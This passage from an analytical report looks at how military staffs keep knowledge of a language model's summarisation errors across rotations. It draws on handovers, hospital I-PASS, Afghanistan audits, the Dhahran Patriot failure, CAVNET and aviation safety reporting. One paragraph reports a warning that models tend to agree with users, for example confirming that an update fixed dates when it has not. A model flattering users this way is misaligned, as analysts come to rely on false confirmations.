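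For each of its twelve patterns, the invented section could collect two bad summaries and two good summaries of similar reports, making a practice set of 48. The newcomer would judge each summary, compare it with the original and then read the description of the pattern. Mozannar and colleagues used this order but didn't compare it with giving the rule first. At three minutes per summary, the set would take less than two and a half hours. At work, an analyst who opens the original of one report in five would need about 150 working days, or seven months, to discover two errors of a given kind.

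The good summaries keep her from learning to reject everything, and they show her where a pattern doesn't apply. But half the practice summaries are wrong, compared with only 5% of the real ones, so she may end up trusting the model too little. A set with 24 errors at the real rate would need 480 summaries and take 24 hours, so it is more practical to tell her the real rates. The section should also keep a few cases back for a final test, because catching errors in summaries she has never seen would show that she has learned the patterns and not just memorized the answers.

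When the vendor updates the model, the staff can run old reports through the new version and revise the descriptions, much as Cabrera and colleagues suggest developers do. One correct summary is weak evidence that a failure has been fixed, because the old version correctly summarized 73% of the reports that fit a pattern. If the new version correctly summarizes ten randomly chosen reports that fit the same pattern, the failure has probably disappeared or become rarer, because the old version would get all ten right only about 4.5% of the time.

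But old failures can't reveal new kinds of error. The new version may make mistakes on reports that the old one always summarised correctly, and staff will find these only if somebody still reads a few original reports at random.

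## How much passes from outgoing to incoming staff in a handover?

Nobody seems to have measured how much of a staff's knowledge about its AI tools passes to the incoming staff in a handover. Most of it could pass if outgoing and incoming staff spent two weeks working and checking the tools' output together. Military units often can't arrange that, so a newcomer may get a few hours with her predecessor or only a folder.

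### Watching, then doing

In a full military handover, the newcomer first watches the outgoing person work, then does the work while the outgoing person watches. American soldiers call these stages the right seat ride and the left seat ride, after the passenger's and driver's seats in a car.

The U.S. Army field manual *Tactics* (2023) defines a relief in place as an operation in which an incoming unit replaces all or part of another and takes over its mission and area. The units can exchange everyone at once or one element after another. Exchanging everyone at once is quickest but easiest for an enemy to notice.

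In *Transition into the mission*, Charles describes how handovers worked in Afghanistan around 2010, when he was a lieutenant colonel in an agricultural development team. A small advance party arrived first, checked the inventory and learned the outgoing team's current methods, which it passed on by video to colleagues still training in Indiana. Normally, the rest of the incoming unit then joins the outgoing one on missions and gradually takes them over. This overlap lasts five to ten days and ends with a transfer of authority, when the new unit formally becomes responsible.

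*Optimizing Army Leader Changeover* (Rushing, 2025) gives the usual overlap for individuals as two weeks in most Army jobs and 30 days for people taking command. Commanders get longer mainly because they have to account for the unit's property. That inventory covers equipment such as radios, but nobody has to sign for knowledge of how an AI tool fails.

In the invented intelligence section, two weeks would be enough to see most of the patterns in action. Suppose that the sergeant's successor sits beside her while she opens the original of every report that fits one of her three patterns. An average pattern in that section causes two errors every three working days. If errors arrive at random, the chance that the pair see none of a given kind in d working days is

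e^(−2d/3)

The chance that a given error pattern won't appear during the overlap is about 0.1% for ten working days, 4% for five and 26% for two. With a two-day overlap, the successor could easily miss one of the three patterns. A pattern that causes only one error a month has a 61% chance of not appearing even in ten working days, so the sergeant needs saved examples to pass it on.

The supervised stage is just as important. A successor who has watched the sergeant catch errors for a week may still miss the next one himself, as most of the Berlin trainees did when they had only heard that their aid could fail. If he checks the morning's summaries alone and the sergeant reviews them after lunch, she can see which errors he missed while there is still time to explain them.

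Some Army leaders want to require this kind of overlap. The U.S. Army's *Taking the Baton* describes an experiment in which every colonel's handover follows a detailed two-week plan that a general drafts and manages. The article itself calls the evidence that this works anecdotal.

### When the predecessor has already gone

Rushing, a captain at the Center for Army Lessons Learned, drew on interviews with leaders from sergeant first class to colonel and feedback from 21 soldiers, and found that the standard two-week handover was often impossible. Appointments with movers, family events and operations cut handovers to days or hours, and some people left before their successors arrived because the Army doesn't always synchronise the two moves. Newcomers then relied on their subordinates as "continuity books". A continuity book is traditionally a binder of procedures, schedules and contacts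 left for a successor, though it is now usually a folder on a shared drive.

Asking the people who remain works for a pattern that several of them know, but not for the sergeant's three.

Units can also miss their overlap. Charles's team had none because of transport schedules, so the outgoing team left 11 people behind for a shortened handover. This was sensible, but those 11 could teach only what they knew. A headquarters that did the same would have to choose who stays, and it might overlook the person who knows most about the language model.

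Rushing argues that even without a good handover, newcomers eventually learn about their people, their computer systems and the unit's routine through ordinary work. They are much less likely to find out about projects already under way, so they duplicate work. They are probably also less likely to learn about an AI tool's failure patterns, because nothing in their first week requires anyone to mention them.

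Rushing recommends a one-page brief and a well-organised shared folder. He presents this as his own view, and doesn't report how often handovers failed or test whether the brief would help. The U.S. Army already had written guidance in the *Army Leader Transitions Handbook* (2017), which covers the period from a leader's first notice of a new job to the first 90 days and beyond, but describes itself as a "menu of ideas".

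A good handover folder can still leave out the reasons behind a procedure. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, studied two research teams and their own group at Microsoft, all of which used AI agents to some extent. In a scientific team, people who passed on agent-written code and analyses often explained what the agent had done but not why, which the next person needed to know to continue. The team kept a shared store of documents, but it didn't highlight changes and people didn't always check it for updates. In the researchers' own store, the written goals stayed the same while the thinking behind the work changed.

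These are small, civilian cases, which the researchers call illustrative. But a missing reason is what led the new lieutenant in the invented section to delete the checklist line about similarly named units.

### Yearly rotations in Afghanistan

The best-known evidence of failed military handovers comes from the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), which Congress created to oversee US reconstruction spending there. *What We Need to Learn* (SIGAR, 2021) reports that military and civilian tours in Afghanistan typically lasted less than a year. Staff began preparing to leave around the time they had settled in, and had too little time with their replacements to hand over the work. SIGAR calls the result an "annual lobotomy", in which new staff repeated their predecessors' mistakes.

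It gives two examples from the command that equipped the Afghan forces. In 2013 incoming staff requested $195.2 million worth of specialised cargo trucks without knowing that the White House and the National Security Council had already approved an identical request from their predecessors. They bought the trucks, which the Afghan government didn't need. In 2016 a new rotation asked for ammunition that the previous one had decided was unnecessary.

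Army Times' *Why 20 years wasn't enough to train the Afghan army to win* (2023) describes SIGAR's finding that teams of American trainers seldom handed over thoroughly and often knew little about what earlier teams had taught. Each new unit taught the same basic small-arms tactics, which helped keep the Afghan forces at a junior level. A staff that changed every year could get stuck in the same way with an AI tool, rediscovering each autumn that it drops dates and leaving before anyone had worked out why it counts some convoys twice.

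John Sopko, who led SIGAR, told Congress that new arrivals in Afghanistan had little or no knowledge of what their predecessors had been doing or what had worked (Sopko, 2020). In an earlier speech, he traced the problem back to Vietnam, quoting John Paul Vann, an early American adviser there, who complained of having "one year's experience twelve times over" (SIGAR, 2018).

SIGAR drew on more than 760 interviews and thousands of government documents, but these covered the whole reconstruction effort, and it didn't count how many handovers went well. A good handover leaves no duplicate order for an inspector to find. The evidence therefore shows that some handovers failed and that failures could be very expensive, but not what share of knowledge they typically lost. Rotation wasn't the only cause of the truck purchase, because staff were also under pressure to spend money quickly. In an opening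 letter, Sopko thanks officials at the Defense Department, the State Department and the US aid agency for their feedback, but this isn't a formal reply to the finding about rotations.

The trucks are still a worrying precedent. The new staff didn't know about the order even though it was large, recent and on record in Washington. A language model's tendency to state possibilities as facts may not be on record anywhere.

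### What hospitals gained from a structured handover

Hospitals have much better data, because doctors hand over their patients at every change of shift and researchers can count the errors that follow. The best-measured programme is I-PASS, named after the five things that a handover should contain:

- illness severity, meaning how sick the patient is
- patient summary
- action list
- situation awareness and contingency plans, meaning what might go wrong and what to do then
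- synthesis by receiver, in which the incoming doctor restates what she has heard

Starmer and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, introduced the five headings for spoken and written handovers among residents, who are doctors in specialist training, at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. All nine had paediatric training programmes, with 36 to 182 residents each, according to MDedge's *Inpatient handoff program reduced errors*. The hospitals also trained the residents, had senior doctors observe them, and ran a campaign to keep the practice going.

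Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 per 100 admissions before the programme to 18.8 afterwards, a drop of 23%. Preventable errors that harmed a patient fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100, or about one fewer for every 70 admissions.

The researchers compared each hospital with its own past, without a control group or random assignment, so other improvements during those years may account for part of the drop. They also introduced all the changes together, so a staff that copied the five headings onto a form but skipped the training and observation couldn't expect the same result.

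Later studies support the programme's effect on handovers more clearly than its effect on patients. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 written handovers. Eighteen months after the programme began, eight of nine quality measures were still better than before, but outcomes such as readmissions and urinary infections had not changed significantly. Such outcomes have many causes besides poor handovers, so a real benefit could be hard to detect.

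*Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* says the method's most evident weakness is getting people to keep using it. It cites a 2016 study in which a structured electronic form raised trainees' compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* says more study is needed on whether the practice lasts among more experienced doctors. This matters for a headquarters staffed by experienced majors and senior sergeants.

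The contingency plan and the restatement would transfer most easily to staff work. "If the report is more than a week old, copy the date from the original" is already a contingency plan. For the restatement, the sergeant's successor could explain her three patterns back to her, so that she can correct him before she leaves.

The biggest difference between medical and military handovers is the timescale. A doctor coming on shift needs the information within hours, can examine the patient herself, and can usually ask her colleague the next day. The sergeant's successor may need a warning eight months later, about a report that nobody has written yet, when the sergeant is at another base. Doctors also get far more practice. A resident who hands over once a day does so more often in two weeks than an officer on 36-month tours does in twenty years, so a headquarters can't rely on habit as much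 and would need a written prompt each time.

The 23% measures the fall in errors of every kind, including many unrelated to handovers, so a headquarters also can't use it to work out how much knowledge a good handover passes on.

### Several handovers in a row

Even a fairly good handover loses a great deal when people repeat it. Let p be the chance that a handover passes a given failure pattern on to the successor. If nobody learns the pattern again independently, the chance that it survives n handovers is

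p^n

The table starts with someone who knows twelve patterns. All the values of p are invented.

| Chance of passing a pattern on | Left after one handover | Left after three | Left after five | Patterns left after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 13% | 3% | 1.5 of 12 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 51% | 33% | 6.1 of 12 |
| 0.95 | 95% | 86% | 77% | 10.3 of 12 |

If each error pattern has an 80% chance of being passed on at each handover, about half the patterns are lost after three handovers. That takes nine years if each person stays 36 months, but three years with yearly rotations. The American effort in Afghanistan lasted roughly twenty years, which would mean twenty yearly teams and nineteen handovers. A pattern would have a 1.4% chance of surviving all nineteen, or a 38% chance if the rate at each handover were 95%.

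Missed overlaps greatly reduce how much knowledge survives a series of handovers. For example, if a handover passes on 95% of the known error patterns when the two people overlap and 50% when they don't, and half of all handovers have no overlap, the average handover passes on 72.5%. After three handovers, only about 38% of the patterns would remain.

The chain is too pessimistic about patterns that newcomers can find for themselves. Let r be the chance that someone who didn't receive a pattern discovers it during her tour. Over many handovers, the share of such patterns that people know by the end of their tours settles at

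r / (1 − p(1 − r))

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.95 raises this share from 95% to 99% for an easy pattern, with r at 0.9, and from 18% to 69% for a hard one, with r at 0.1. Telling the successor about dropped dates saves him some early mistakes, but he would probably have noticed the missing dates on his own. If the sergeant has only an afternoon with him, she should spend most of it on the patterns that took her longest to learn.

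The formulas apply to a post with one holder, like the sergeant's, or to a unit that leaves all at once. In a section where people leave one at a time, the remaining colleagues can also tell the newcomer about an error pattern, so knowledge of it is less likely to be lost.

### What a checklist for AI tools would need

No published military handover checklist seems to mention AI tools, though units may have their own. Rushing's proposed page has headings for urgent tasks, recurring meetings, digital resources, and current projects and problems, but none for AI. The *2025 Ranger Medic Handbook* tells units to pass on "everything possible" during a relief in place, which is good advice but doesn't help anyone decide what to mention first.

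The Army has written detailed handover lists for single subjects. The *Commander's Guide to Money as a Weapons System Handbook* (2009) has one for a unit's funds. Before anyone who made payments or placed orders leaves the theatre, the outgoing unit must clear that person's accounts. Its commander should also list every project starting or awaiting approval. A list for AI tools could be much shorter than this one.

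| Item | What the invented section might write |
|---|---|
| Tools in use | Model that summarises reports, with its version and last update; any agents the office built, and who can change them |
| Failure patterns | "Report more than a week old: copy the date from the original. About one summary in four drops it. Last checked in May." |
| Reason for each check | "The model merges units with similar names. The two on the list are only examples." |
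| Outputs nobody checks | "Routine supply reports. We compared 50 with the originals in March and found no errors." |
| Saved cases | Folder of good and bad summaries with their originals |
| People to ask | The sergeant's new address, and the analyst who has worked with her on the partner army's reports |

The line on outputs that nobody checks is easy to forget, because people rarely think of not doing something as part of their job.

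The handbook's rule that people settle their accounts before leaving is also worth copying. Before the sergeant leaves, her successor could judge ten saved summaries he hasn't seen, and she could explain any errors he misses. She should fill in the page months ahead and keep it up to date, since he may arrive after she has gone. In that case, a colleague could give him the same ten summaries, with her answers in a separate file.

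## Do lessons-learned systems reach the people who need them?

An official lessons-learned system could still pass on what the sergeant knew if she leaves before her successor arrives. Each US service has an organisation or database that collects, checks and distributes lessons from operations and exercises. Yet audits since the 1990s have repeatedly found that units didn't submit lessons, seldom looked for them, and kept repeating mistakes already on file. The audits covered subjects such as friendly fire and contracting, so their findings apply to AI tools only by analogy.

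### From observation to changed practice

The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide their lessons-learned programme into five phases: discovery, validation, resolution, evaluation and dissemination. Suppose the sergeant in the invented section notices that the model reports the partner army's expected moves as if they had already happened. She writes this up, usually in an after-action report, a unit's official account of what went well or badly and what to do about it. Somebody outside the unit then checks whether the problem is real and matters elsewhere. Somebody with the authority changes a course, a manual or the tool itself, and somebody tests whether the change worked. Other units also have to hear about the lesson.

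Most of this work falls to people who don't use the tool and may never meet the sergeant. She also has little reason to start the process, because she already knows about the problem and will soon move to another base.

### Where lessons stall

GAO's *Military Training* (1995) found problems at every stage of the lessons-learned process. Marine Corps officials estimated that they had received less than half of the after-action reports on major exercises. One major Air Force command collected five lessons from all its units' exercises and operations in 1991, because the units lacked the right software. One of its wings didn't know that the command had a lessons-learned programme and kept its own database. One entry described radar systems identifying friendly aircraft as hostile, a kind of error that Patriot crews faced in 2003.

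Only the Army routinely analysed its lessons for trends. It studied friendly-fire incidents at its main training centre from 1990 to 1993 and drew up a plan to reduce them. Incidents there then fell by more than half. The Navy left out any lesson that resembled one already in its database, so it was hard to tell how often a problem recurred. Under that rule, a database of AI errors would show that a model drops dates, but not whether it does so in one old report in four or one in a thousand.

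Few people looked at the lessons the services had collected. One Air Force command had more than 4,000 lessons on file and received about one request a week in 1994. Some Marines knew nobody in their unit who had used the Marine Corps database, because nobody had taught them how. Navy staff said they were too busy and didn't know how to find lessons quickly.

Many known problems also went unsolved. Joint Staff officials told GAO that poor training on a system for planning air and sea transport had come up in almost every exercise since the early 1980s. A 1993 Air Force report on the operation in Somalia said that earlier reports had documented almost every problem there.

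Rotation probably explains some of this repetition. Marine ground units trained at their main desert centre about once every two years. With 36-month tours, two-thirds of the people who made a mistake on one visit would have left before the next, so a unit could repeat the mistake even though few people had made it twice. But a lessons-learned database is supposed to solve this problem. The Army had the best analysis, yet GAO's *Army Training* (1993) reported that Army units also repeated many of the same mistakes, and that the Army's training command didn't track whether schools used the lessons.

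The Defense Department largely agreed with the 1995 audit and blamed limited resources for the problems it found. The Army's center had about 25 analysts, but the Marine Corps programme had four full-time staff and the Joint Staff's had two analysts and a contractor. GAO eventually closed all eight of its recommendations as implemented. One called for trend analysis, which the department said the Joint Staff still lacked the resources for, so the closures are weak evidence that anything improved for units.

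Since 2006 the services have shared a database, the Joint Lessons Learned Information System (JLLIS). GAO's *Operational Contract Support* (2015) found that commands used it to varying degrees for lessons about hiring contractors during operations, and that people had trouble finding these lessons because the system had no label for the subject and no set place to put them. Lessons about a language model could be hard to find for the same reason if intelligence officers file them under intelligence and supply officers file them under supply.

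Three years later GAO examined how the services shared lessons about the F-35 fighter. According to Washington Technology's *What the F-35 can teach us about not sharing lessons learned* (2018), the services kept their lessons in separate systems, and Marine Corps officials said they relied on personal relationships, such as phone calls to colleagues in the Air Force or Navy. A phone call is quick and lets the caller ask questions, but if both people serve 36-month tours and leave independently, the chance that both are still in their jobs a year later is (2/3)², or 44%.

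The Navy has had similar trouble with lessons from fires during ship maintenance. It collected them but had no consistent way to share them across the service, and GAO concluded that it had lost some as a result, Defense Daily reported.

### The Army closes its lessons center

By mid-July 2026 the Army had inactivated the Center for Army Lessons Learned (CALL), which had run its lessons-learned programme since the 1980s, and moved many of CALL's people and functions to a new Transformation Integration Directorate, according to *Combined Arms Command establishes Transformation Integration Directorate* (Woode, 2026). An October 2025 announcement carried by DVIDS, the military's media service, had said that CALL would keep its title and mission in a wider reorganisation. CALL was still publishing in February 2026, when its *CALL Insider newsletter, 1st QTR, FY26* (2026) covered both JLLIS and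 Quick-Fire, the Army's own system for handling observations. JLLIS seems to have survived, since the Joint Chiefs' website still linked to it in June.

The new directorate could fix one of the faults GAO found. Its acting director, Paul Reese, says a single organisation can now identify a lesson, make the change and measure whether it closed the gap. He expects full results to take a year or two. In the meantime, officers who had learned to take their questions to CALL have to find out who answers them now, much as the captain does after his sergeant leaves.

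An Army training centre has set up three regional lessons-learned teams, for Europe, the Pacific and the American homeland, according to the U.S. Army's *Transformation and optimization, key objectives outlined during MSCoE town hall*. A regional team might take more interest than a national office in the errors a model makes with one partner army's reports.

### The warning before Dhahran

A lessons-learned process can also move quickly and still fail. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base never engaged the missile because of a software fault the Army had known about for two weeks. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains the fault and the Army's response.

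After Patriot's radar detected a possible Scud, the computer used the missile's speed and the time to predict where it would appear next, and searched only that area, called the range gate. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers from the moment the computer started, and the computer converted this count into a number with a fractional part. It could use only 24 bits for that number, so the conversion was slightly off, and the error grew in proportion to the running time. The range gate moved away from the missile by about 6.9 metres for every hour since the last restart.

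| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Army had built Patriot to move around Europe and run for only a few hours at each site, but in the Gulf, batteries stayed in one place. American commanders chose not to attach data recorders because they feared a recorder might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and on 11 February the Army office that maintained the software received their data, which showed that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours of running.

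Officials at that office said that Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. Since the shift was proportional to time, the Israeli data gave the limit directly:

8 hours × 50/20 = 20 hours

Army officials did not work this out at the time. They assumed that only the Israelis ran the system for eight hours or more at a stretch. They did correct the software, and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they told users in a message that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was on its way. They didn't specify how long was too long, because they presumed that no crew would run a battery long enough for it to fail.

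When the Scud arrived four days later, the battery had been running for more than 100 hours, five times the limit. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day. The Army blamed the delay on the time needed to arrange wartime transport.

The crew could have removed the error without the new software by restarting the system, which reset the clock and took 60 to 90 seconds. Restarting every eight hours would have kept the shift to 20% or less and taken at most four and a half minutes a day. The Army's message could have read "restart every eight hours; after 20 hours you cannot track a Scud" without being any longer.

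The case fits the idea that a warning without a usable threshold changes little, but can't prove it. GAO doesn't report whether the crew at Dhahran read the message or how they understood it. A crew that expected an attack might have refused to switch off even for 90 seconds, and a battery that tracked the missile could still have missed it. The Berlin experiments offer the idea some support, since most students told only that their aid could fail missed its first failure. Still, the message gave a crew in its thirtieth hour no way to tell that it had already passed the limit.

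The software office knew about the fault but misunderstood how crews used the system. The crews knew how long they ran it but hadn't learned of the limit. Rotation didn't cause this gap, and one call to a battery in Saudi Arabia might have closed it. A vendor or a central AI office could easily make the same mistake with a language model by assuming that nobody would give it 300 pages at once.

A good threshold for a language model is harder to state, because its error rate usually rises gradually. Suppose the chance of a serious omission from a summary grows by one percentage point for every ten pages. A staff that can tolerate a 5% risk should start checking at 50 pages, and one that can tolerate only 1% should start at ten. A central warning that gave only the 50-page figure would mislead the second staff. A better warning would give the error rates at several lengths, so each staff could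 choose its own limit.

### CAVNET in Baghdad

On 4 April 2004 the 1st Cavalry Division in Baghdad opened CAVNET, a much faster way to share lessons. It was a message board on the military's secret network, where officers posted what they had just learned on patrol. It was mainly for the division's 220 company-level commanders and covered more than 30 kinds of mission. Its founder, Major Patrick Michaelis, described it in Frontline's *innovating and improvising*.

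In Michaelis's best example, an officer reported that insurgents were hiding bombs behind posters of the cleric Moqtada al-Sadr, and that the bombs would explode when soldiers tore the posters down. A commander on the other side of the city read the post and briefed his leaders before a patrol. One of them saw a poster that matched the description and called the bomb-disposal team, who found a bomb behind it.

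The warning worked without any central analysis because the poster was easy to recognise and the reader knew what to do when he saw one. The section's rule about dates in old reports would suit a message board for the same reasons. But a single post is poor evidence of how often something happens, so a log kept by all the users of one tool would be better for patterns that depend on frequency.

By February 2005, company commanders, intelligence staff and others were viewing about 50,000 messages a month. Michaelis had first assumed that access at battalion headquarters would be enough, but company commanders wouldn't go there to read the site. The division then increased the share of companies with a direct connection from 2% in August 2004 to about half. Michaelis said that in areas where every company had a connection, more than 85% of companies used the site daily and two-thirds of battalions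 put material from it into their daily orders.

These figures show that officers used CAVNET. GAO could not say the same of most of the official databases in 1995. The evidence that CAVNET saved lives is a few stories, all from its founder. Frontline gives no count of bombs found through posts and no comparison with units that had no such site. Nextgov's *Knowledge system helps fight bombs* (2004) reports that a senior general made a similar claim for an Army-wide knowledge system the same spring. He said soldiers had learned through it when insurgents stopped using wireless phones to set off bombs.

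Fast sharing can spread risky advice. The destroyer captains were also a peer network, and they recommended backup steering mode to each other though none of them understood its main risk. CAVNET left readers free to adopt, adapt or ignore a post, but the division's lawyers checked whether posts followed the rules on the use of force. That check mattered for posts such as one about a soldier who stopped an erratic driver by pointing his pistol's laser at the man's chest instead of firing a warning shot. An office that shares AI workarounds would also need someone to check them, preferably someone who reads the originals.

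CAVNET also helped with rotation, because the 3rd Infantry Division, which was taking over in Baghdad, could read the posts before and during its relief in place. Michaelis had originally wanted to go further. He said every company-level leader left command with a CD full of material that was usually not passed on, and he proposed that a small team at each base collect, label and post it before the leader departed. Colleagues told him the idea was too hard or not relevant. A rule like this would record the sergeant's knowledge just before she leaves, while the unit can still ask her questions.

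### Asking a language model for the lesson

The Army now wants soldiers to get lessons by asking an AI tool. *Transforming Lessons Learned* (Hillner, 2024, since updated by the Army) reports that one such tool, Quick-Fire, already answers questions in plain language, links its answers to documents and can draft after-action reports. A newer platform, VICTOR, combines answers from existing databases so that soldiers don't have to search each one. A first group of soldiers and civilians began testing it in August, according to *US Army Combined Arms Command advances AI-powered knowledge platform, VICTOR* (U.S. Army, 2026).

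Neither description mentions collecting lessons about AI tools' own errors. Air Force Materiel Command's plan to record lessons from its AI projects at least concerns that subject. Nothing obvious prevents a unit from reporting a language model's failure pattern through a general system such as JLLIS, but readers might overlook the report among everything else there.

VICTOR could make such a report much easier to find. Contracting lessons in JLLIS were hard to find because users had to know which label the author had chosen, but a VICTOR user can ask, "Does the model get dates wrong?" The Army also plans to update a soldier's profile on transfer so that it brings up the tactics and procedures for the new area, Reese said in AFCEA's *Army Progressing on AI Systems for Modernization* (2026). A newcomer would then get local lessons without meeting his predecessor.

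Better search can't find what nobody wrote down, though. For the sergeant's pattern to help a stranger, she has to report it, the pattern has to pass validation, and the stranger has to find it and act on it. If the chances of these four steps are s, v, f and a, the chance that the lesson works is

s × v × f × a

If s is 0.5, close to the Marine Corps' estimate for its reports, and we use invented values of 0.8 for v, 0.2 for f and 0.5 for a, the result is 4%. An AI search tool that raised f to 0.8 would quadruple the result to 16%, but even a perfect one couldn't raise it above 20%.

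A language model also makes its own errors. It can miss the one relevant lesson, merge advice about two versions of a tool into an answer that fits neither, or drop the condition that made a lesson useful, so that "after 20 hours" becomes "after long use". The News International's *AI on the battlefield* reported that Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger now at a Washington think tank, had warned that such models' tendency to agree with the user could cause serious problems in intelligence analysis. An officer who asks whether he can stop checking dates "now that the update has fixed them" may get a yes even if it hasn't.

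VICTOR's chatbot cites the posts it draws on, and the Army's chief technology officer says this reduces the risk of error, according to International Business Times UK. Citations probably help, since Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on a model's wrong answers when it gave sources. But checking a citation won't catch an error in the cited document. Suppose a model drafting an after-action report has a 5% chance of dropping the word "possibly" from a claim, and a second model has the same chance of dropping it when answering a question from that report. The word then has about a 10% chance of being lost. In about half of those cases the first model removed it, so a reader who follows the citation will find that the report matches the answer.

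The Army's announcement gives no error rate for VICTOR. MeriTalk's *Army Eyes Pre-Christmas Launch for 'Victor' AI Tool* (2026) reports that Lieutenant General James Isenhower, whose command is building the tool, hoped in September to launch it before Christmas if two conditions were met. VICTOR must have access to enough databases, and soldiers must be able to reach it easily from their own devices. Neither condition sets a limit on wrong answers, though Isenhower also said that he didn't want to launch it "where it disappoints".

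The Dhahran warning of 21 February 1991 would make a good test case. Testers could give the system only that message and ask how many hours a Patriot battery can safely run. The right answer is that the message gives no limit and the crew should ask the software office. A plausible number would be more dangerous than the original message, because the crew would think they had a safe limit.

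## Would a shared error log hold the knowledge?

A staff can also keep its own error log, a shared record where users of a tool write down its individual errors without waiting for a central organisation to validate each lesson. The log could hold most of what a unit learns about its AI tools if people write in it, read it, and retest its entries whenever the model changes. Nobody seems to have followed such a log through several rotations of a military staff. The closest evidence comes from a reporting system for pilots, interviews about a sales tool, and the instruction files that programmers write for AI agents.

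### What an entry records

A useful entry records the task, the type of input, the wrong output, how somebody caught it, the model version, the date, and whether the error recurred when somebody ran the same input again. In the invented intelligence section, the sergeant might write this one:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Summary of a report for the morning briefing |
| Type of input | Partner army's daily report, with sightings and forecasts in the same paragraph |
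| Wrong output | "The supply company has reached the crossing." The original expects it there on Thursday. |
| How I caught it | The company seemed to have arrived before its fuel, so I opened the original. Nobody else had seen the summary yet. |
| Model version and date | Version from the April update; 14 May |
| Retest | Ran the same report five more times that afternoon. Four summaries had the same error. |
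| Files | Original report and all six summaries |

The sergeant hasn't explained the error and doesn't need to. People often explain a tool's failures wrongly, as the StarCraft players did. If she wrote only "the model doesn't understand logistics", she would pass on a false belief to her successor. A colleague can later use the saved files to write a behaviour description for newcomers.

The retest is useful because a language model can summarise the same report differently each time. An error that recurs in four of five runs is a fairly stable response to that report, while one that never recurs may have been a fluke. Neither result shows how the model handles similar reports, so the section still needs several log entries before it can call an error a pattern.

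Sharing entries helps people learn much faster. In the invented section, an analyst who opens one original in five discovers about five errors of an average kind in eighteen months. Ten analysts who pool their discoveries find about 50 in the same period, so they reach five in less than two months. They can also compare those five side by side, whereas one person would have to remember errors from the previous year.

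### Why pilots report their mistakes

Aviation has a well-known precedent for a shared error log. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew reported a hazard to their company, but there was no way to pass the information to other airlines (NASA, 2021). In December, TWA Flight 514 crashed in a way that the United incident had foreshadowed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others use it to report mistakes and hazards.

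The FAA wants safety reports from people it can punish. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that its role as regulator would discourage people from trusting the reporting system, so it asked NASA to collect the reports. NASA (2021) describes itself as an "honest-broker", separate from the reporter's employer and the regulator.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, which has figures up to December 2023, describes the protection for reporters. NASA removes all identifying details, returns the strip with the reporter's name on it, and destroys the original report. The FAA may still find that the reporter broke a rule, but it won't fine her or suspend her certificate if the violation was unintentional and the event didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. She must also report within ten days, and the FAA must not have found her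 in violation during the previous five years. NASA states that it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. The protection probably helps, but the figures don't show how much, because people can now also report online.

Two analysts screen each report within five working days. They group reports about the same event, and may telephone a reporter to clarify something. By the end of 2023, the system had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 safety alerts, or about one for every 278 reports. One alert in 2023 concerned a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. A published chart and the controllers' chart gave different directions for it, a conflict that someone with only one of the charts couldn't have spotted. The FAA committed to correcting it.

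This analysis costs money. In an older article, InvestigateWest reported that about ten part-time experts reviewed every report but fully processed only 20% of them. The system's director said at the time that its funding had not grown since 1997.

The number of reports can also mislead. The overview article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* cautions that the reports are not a statistically valid sample, though people often treat them as one. Reporting is voluntary, and a pilot who fears a penalty has an extra reason to report.

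An AI error log would also leave out the checks that found no error. Suppose that in one month the section opens the originals of 45 old reports and finds 12 dropped dates. It also checks five convoy counts and finds four errors. The log then has three times as many entries about dates as about convoys, but the error rates are 27% for dates and 80% for convoys. To compare the rates, the staff have to record clean checks too, and a tick in a column is enough.

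Public collections such as the AI Incident Database can't replace a unit's own log. They mostly gather news reports of cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, and journalists rarely report errors like a date missing from a summary.

### Blame and workload in a small office

Staff might not report errors for fear of blame. Logging an AI tool's mistake should be less risky than reporting one's own, but if a bad summary has already reached a briefing, the entry also shows that somebody didn't open the original document.

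Log entries can't be anonymous in a ten-person section. Only the sergeant reads the partner army's reports, so everyone will know she wrote the entries about those reports. Her name on those entries is also useful, because it tells newcomers whom to ask.

The section could copy the limited immunity instead. Its commander could promise that an honest mistake won't count against anyone who logs it within, say, ten days. The log could name the person who caught the error and leave out the person who missed it. Investigators would need every name after a wrong strike, so the commander couldn't promise to withhold any in those cases, just as ASRS excludes accidents. The promise should also be in the unit's standing orders, since the commander will move on too and his successor may think differently.

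Workload is a reasonable objection. If every entry takes three minutes, logging the eight errors that the section catches each day would take 24 minutes, or about 100 hours a year. Most of these entries would describe another dropped date. The section could instead write five full entries for each of its twelve patterns, which would take three hours, and then add a tick each time a pattern recurs. It would write further full entries only for errors that fit no pattern or look different from the saved ones. Software could fill in the date, the model version and the two texts, so the analyst would add only a line or two.

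Somebody also has to merge duplicates and write a description of each group of related entries. Otherwise, a log with 800 entries is of little use to a newcomer in her first week.

### Getting people to read it

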